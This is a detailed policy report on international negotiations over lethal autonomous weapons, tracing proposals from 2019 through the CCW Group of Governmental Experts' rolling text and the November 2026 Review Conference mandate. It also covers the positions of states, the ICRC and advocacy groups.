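Diplomats came to call the combination of bans and rules the "two-tier" approach. The first tier prohibits some autonomous weapons, and the second restricts the design and use of the others. By early 2023, according to the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a broad range of countries generally agreed on this approach, including many that were developing the technology. They still disagreed about whether it required a treaty or national standards would be enough.

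The approach spread partly because governments could put very different things in the first tier. In 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Hardly any army would want such systems. The same year, China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Its criteria for an unacceptable weapon included that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could evolve by learning beyond what people expected, so a weapon with an off switch would seem to fall outside the unacceptable category.

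The 2019 scheme differs from the two-tier approach in two main ways. It places a general obligation above both tiers, which a two-tier text lacks unless one is added. It also bans targeting people, which most two-tier proposals do not. The drone from the last section, which attacks anyone standing in a walled compound while its operator watches, would be illegal under the ICRC's recommendations and the Group of 10's. Under Chile and Mexico's draft, it could be legal if its operator could control it and it complied with IHL.

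The Campaign, by contrast, strengthened its position on weapons that target people. In its May 2020 commentary, it still wrote only that a treaty "could" prohibit them. By November, Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020) listed them first among the systems that states must prohibit. The ICRC announced its position six months later, so its announcement cannot explain the change. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots*, a pamphlet from November 2021, again puts this ban ahead of the one on uncontrollable systems, on a page headed "Key Elements of a Treaty". It also explains the ban on uncontrollable systems more concretely than the 2019 paper did. Systems count as uncontrollable if people cannot limit where and how long they operate, or cannot predict or understand what will trigger them.

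### From Geneva to New York

The GGE could not agree on a report for the December 2021 Review Conference, as Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* records. Human Rights Watch found that most states that expressed a view at the autumn session wanted new law. These included at least 20 individual countries and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states. Portugal suggested a non-binding compendium of existing law. It did not intend the compendium to replace a treaty, but several opponents of a treaty took up the idea. Austria objected that academics and civil society had already done this work, and the Philippines called the proposal a "distraction".

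The conference met from 13 to 17 December and gave no mandate to negotiate. It gave the GGE ten more days in 2022 to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus, taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols. With that reference to the protocols, a treaty remained one option among several.

Rival texts followed, and UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) collects those submitted in 2022, including a draft Protocol VI to the CCW. The Philippine News Agency named ten states behind the draft treaty, mostly members of the group that had formed in 2021. The draft would require countries to retain meaningful human control throughout a system's life cycle.

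The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom offered "principles and good practices" instead. In 2023 they turned these into "draft articles", which looked like a treaty but prohibited only what IHL already forbade, such as designing an autonomous weapon to attack civilians. The Campaign's most important opponents had now adopted the two-tier form, but without the new law it was meant to contain.

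In May 2023 the GGE agreed on a short report, which concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. It also concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. The Campaign had listed similar limits in 2019 as operational components of control, though the report's wording is closer to the ICRC's. The phrase "when necessary" lets each government judge when the limits are needed.

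Supporters of a treaty had also begun to organise by region. In February 2023, representatives of 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument (The Tico Times, *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*, 2023). The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* compares their communiqué with the proposals of the Campaign and the ICRC, and finds that all three support a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community issued its own declaration in September 2023.

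Austria then led a resolution through the General Assembly, where no single state could block it. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The United States could vote in favour while still opposing a treaty because the resolution did not start negotiations. In the resolution, the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the challenges of autonomous weapons, in particular through the GGE, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on these challenges and on the role of humans in the use of force.

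The resulting United Nations report, published in 2024, includes a joint submission by 14 states, eight of which had belonged to the Group of 10 in 2021.

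## The draft text and the 2026 Review Conference

At their annual meeting in 2023, the CCW's parties gave the GGE a mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Leaving the instrument's nature open allowed opponents of a treaty to take part, since the result might be voluntary guidelines. The GGE had until 2026 to complete this work. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft during the second session of 2024 and kept revising it. Diplomats called it the rolling text.

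### The rolling text and the 2019 elements

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has the same basic structure as *Key Elements*, with prohibitions and positive obligations, but its content is weaker in most places.

| Subject | *Key Elements* (2019) | Rolling text (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | All that select and engage targets based on sensor inputs | LAWS that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention |
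| Settings covered | Armed conflict and policing | Armed conflict |
| Human control | General duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with international law |
| Uncontrollable weapons | Ban on development, production and use | Ban on use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires |
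| Weapons that target people | Possible ban | No ban, but states "should" restrict use to military objects |
| Time, area and types of target | Options for binding limits | States "should" limit them |
| Changes made by the system | A reason to treat a weapon as uncontrollable | States "should" prevent significant changes to mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning |
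| Stopping the weapon | A person should be able to intervene | States "should" ensure timely deactivation, a self-destruct mechanism or similar |
| Compliance | Reporting, verification or cooperative measures, regular meetings | National legal reviews and investigations, voluntary exchange of practices |

The most important difference is probably the wording on human control. The Campaign wanted human control to be a duty in its own right, but the rolling text treats it as a means of complying with the law, as the United States had described it in 2018. A government that believed its weapon could comply with IHL under very little supervision could argue that the context required no more. If machines one day applied the rules better than soldiers do, human control would lose its purpose under the rolling text but would still be a duty under the Campaign's proposal.

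The draft text leaves out policing because it applies only within the scope of the CCW, which deals with armed conflict. The phrase that sets this limit was still in square brackets, which usually means that states had not agreed on it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warned that weapons built to target people could end up in police hands. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC thought such weapons would probably be incompatible with that standard.

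Otherwise the scope is fairly broad. A weapon is covered even if an operator has set the target parameters in advance, so the hypothetical anti-radar munition would be covered. The text leaves room to exclude certain types of system later.

Most of the rolling text's prohibitions repeat existing law, such as the bans on attacking civilians and on using inherently indiscriminate weapons. A more interesting one bans weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The Campaign's equivalent covered only weapons that are uncontrollable by nature, so it did not cover the anti-radar munition, even on its long search over towns. The ban in the rolling text depends on the circumstances of each use, so it might cover that mission. But the standard is whatever IHL already requires, so governments that disagree about IHL would also disagree about what the ban covers.

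The text would also bar states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. *Key Elements* had left out stockpiling and transfer. States could still keep or acquire a minimum number of these weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers called this a loophole at an online meeting in January. The chair replied that the exception came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. One participant objected that the draft had borrowed it without that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

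The draft text's practical measures come closest to the Campaign's components of control. They also limit the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself, which the Campaign had not listed. This limit would help address Article 36's concern that a state might treat one long deployment as a single attack. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots urged states to keep everything in the text related to meaningful human control and to use the text as the basis for negotiating a treaty.

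Human Rights Watch objected to one deletion in particular. An earlier version had called for states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. The December version called only for them to be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects. A commander might know from tests roughly how a weapon will perform even if nobody can explain why it selects one vehicle over another. Human Rights Watch argued that human control could not be meaningful without the deleted characteristics.

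It also asked for bans on targeting people and on systems that inherently lack human control. It said it would accept the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control", as long as the ban was explicit.

### What the GGE adopted in September 2026

The United States still objected to the Geneva wording. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that at the March session the US delegation refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations resisted. Varella connects the American position with a dispute a few weeks earlier, in which the US government labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to lift its ban on the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons.

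In July the chair turned the rolling text into a draft report, which included some of the language that Human Rights Watch had found missing. The ICRC noted that the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, though now among the duties that apply throughout a weapon's life cycle. The draft also kept the ban on weapons with effects that nobody could anticipate and limit. But it dropped the recommendation to use LAWS only against military objects, which had been the closest thing in the text to a rule against targeting people, since a person is not an object. The ICRC asked states to restore the recommendation in a firmer form and to ban weapons triggered by the presence of people. Even without these additions, it considered the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty.

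The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September. On the last evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline, and the group adopted its report by consensus. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from a Japanese news site, gives the fullest account of the contents. States kept a responsible human chain of command, appropriate limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. They also kept measures against biased data and "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily, as well as the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

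The draft text no longer includes the ban on unpredictable weapons, despite broad support for it. The ICRC noted this in a later paper and found that the group had only confirmed general principles of IHL, without agreeing on the content of new prohibitions or restrictions. The phrase "human judgement and control" also seems to have changed. In September, speakers referred to "control and human judgement", where "human" no longer clearly describes "control".

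The definition of LAWS gained an exception for attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific targets and the timing. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair said for the record that the exception applies when people choose a group, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the weapon remains covered by the definition. On that reading, the anti-radar munition is still a LAWS. The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, after the group had declined to adopt proposals based on its purpose or primary function.

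Opinions of the report differed widely. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", while *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, described three years of talks that had ended with the safeguards removed. A week after the adoption, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations. But it also called the result "a solid basis" and wanted negotiations to begin from it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly said that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation.

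These judgements can be reconciled, because a weak text can still be a starting point if negotiators are free to add to it. Supporters of a treaty also had a tactical reason to call the text sufficient, since it was the only one that everyone had accepted. But as a set of rules it adds little to existing law, which is partly why everyone could accept it. Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating that the elements created no new legal obligations, did not require constant direct human control, and should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

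### The General Assembly

Meanwhile, the General Assembly kept passing resolutions. Resolution 79/62 of 2 December 2024 led to open informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Participants could discuss questions that did not fit easily within the CCW, including human rights, but had no power to negotiate.

The UN General Assembly's next resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, adopted on 1 December 2025, supported the work in Geneva. The Assembly asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". It noted the Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, but did not make that call itself. It also affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons.

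On 29 October 2026, the First Committee adopted a text with stronger wording, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, which had voted for the milder resolution of 2023. China abstained. The full Assembly normally votes on such texts in December, and no vote on this one had been reported by late November.

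The 163 votes may include states that did not want a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. A stricter count in early September by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the Campaign, found 76 states that had supported negotiations based on the GGE's text, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. But they had endorsed versions dating from May 2025 to the start of the final session, before the last cuts. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often in March 2026, the project found that 13 supported a legal instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position. Opposition was therefore stronger among the states most active in the talks than the overall totals suggest.

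### Three proposals for the Review Conference

The GGE had left the decision on its future to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The conference had three main proposals to consider.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol within a year. Their plan provided for 25 days of talks over three sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The plan listed no prohibitions. The seven argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements, and that another round of discussion would only repeat the old arguments.

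Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on LAWS, suggested a slower timetable on 23 October. States would negotiate for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and finish with a draft protocol. The Campaign preferred the one-year deadline. It urged states in advance to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol or left the result open, and called such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

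The United States proposed a non-binding document in a working paper of 4 November. According to 日本時事新聞, it argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it immediately, without ratification. It also repeated its earlier arguments that autonomy could spare civilians and that new legal limits were unnecessary. The group would meet for ten days a year, finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next review conference in 2031.

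The American argument about speed has some merit, since the CCW's last protocol dates from 2003, but a five-year process seems a poor way to take advantage of speed.

Russia had said in September that it still saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions".

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Partway through the week, the Campaign announced that, by its own count, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Reuters put the number at around 100 (The Jerusalem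 Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group, and clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but Reuters also attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition.

Peru's proposal began the week with majority support, and about a dozen states backed the one-year version. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Peru's proposal were in square brackets. Delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Under another heavily qualified sentence, the group would mainly have clarified or codified existing law and developed new rules only "where necessary".

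A compromise on Friday afternoon called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed able to explain the term. The majority made repeated concessions during the night. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without that presumption.

At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text that no longer committed states to a treaty, only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and diplomats said in the corridors that its delegation claimed it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions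 was gone. The conference ended after four o'clock on Saturday 21 November.

Under the final mandate, the GGE is to draw up an instrument by consensus, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how to implement them. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing, and will recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The chair will brief the annual meeting of 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group will report to the 2028 meeting.

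Peru proposed the deadline, and the United States wanted the ten days a year. This is some progress from 2023, because the group must now write an instrument and not just its elements, and it has two years instead of three. The conference also endorsed the elements adopted in September, but none of this commits any state to a treaty.

### Reactions

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). An unnamed diplomat told Reuters that military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that "at least it remains a possibility".

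The ICRC was more critical. During the conference it published *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal to states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Afterwards, it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, which it called a missed opportunity. It repeated its call for a treaty with the bans it had recommended in 2021, and took some comfort in the overwhelming majority that had supported negotiations.

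The Campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The mandate specified no outcome, so by the standard the Campaign had set in October, states should have rejected it. Løvold concluded that governments serious about new rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW.

Russia and the United States kept the process they had sought, which either of them can stop. Both would have to agree to a recommendation in 2028 to make the instrument binding, first in the GGE and then at the meeting of the parties.
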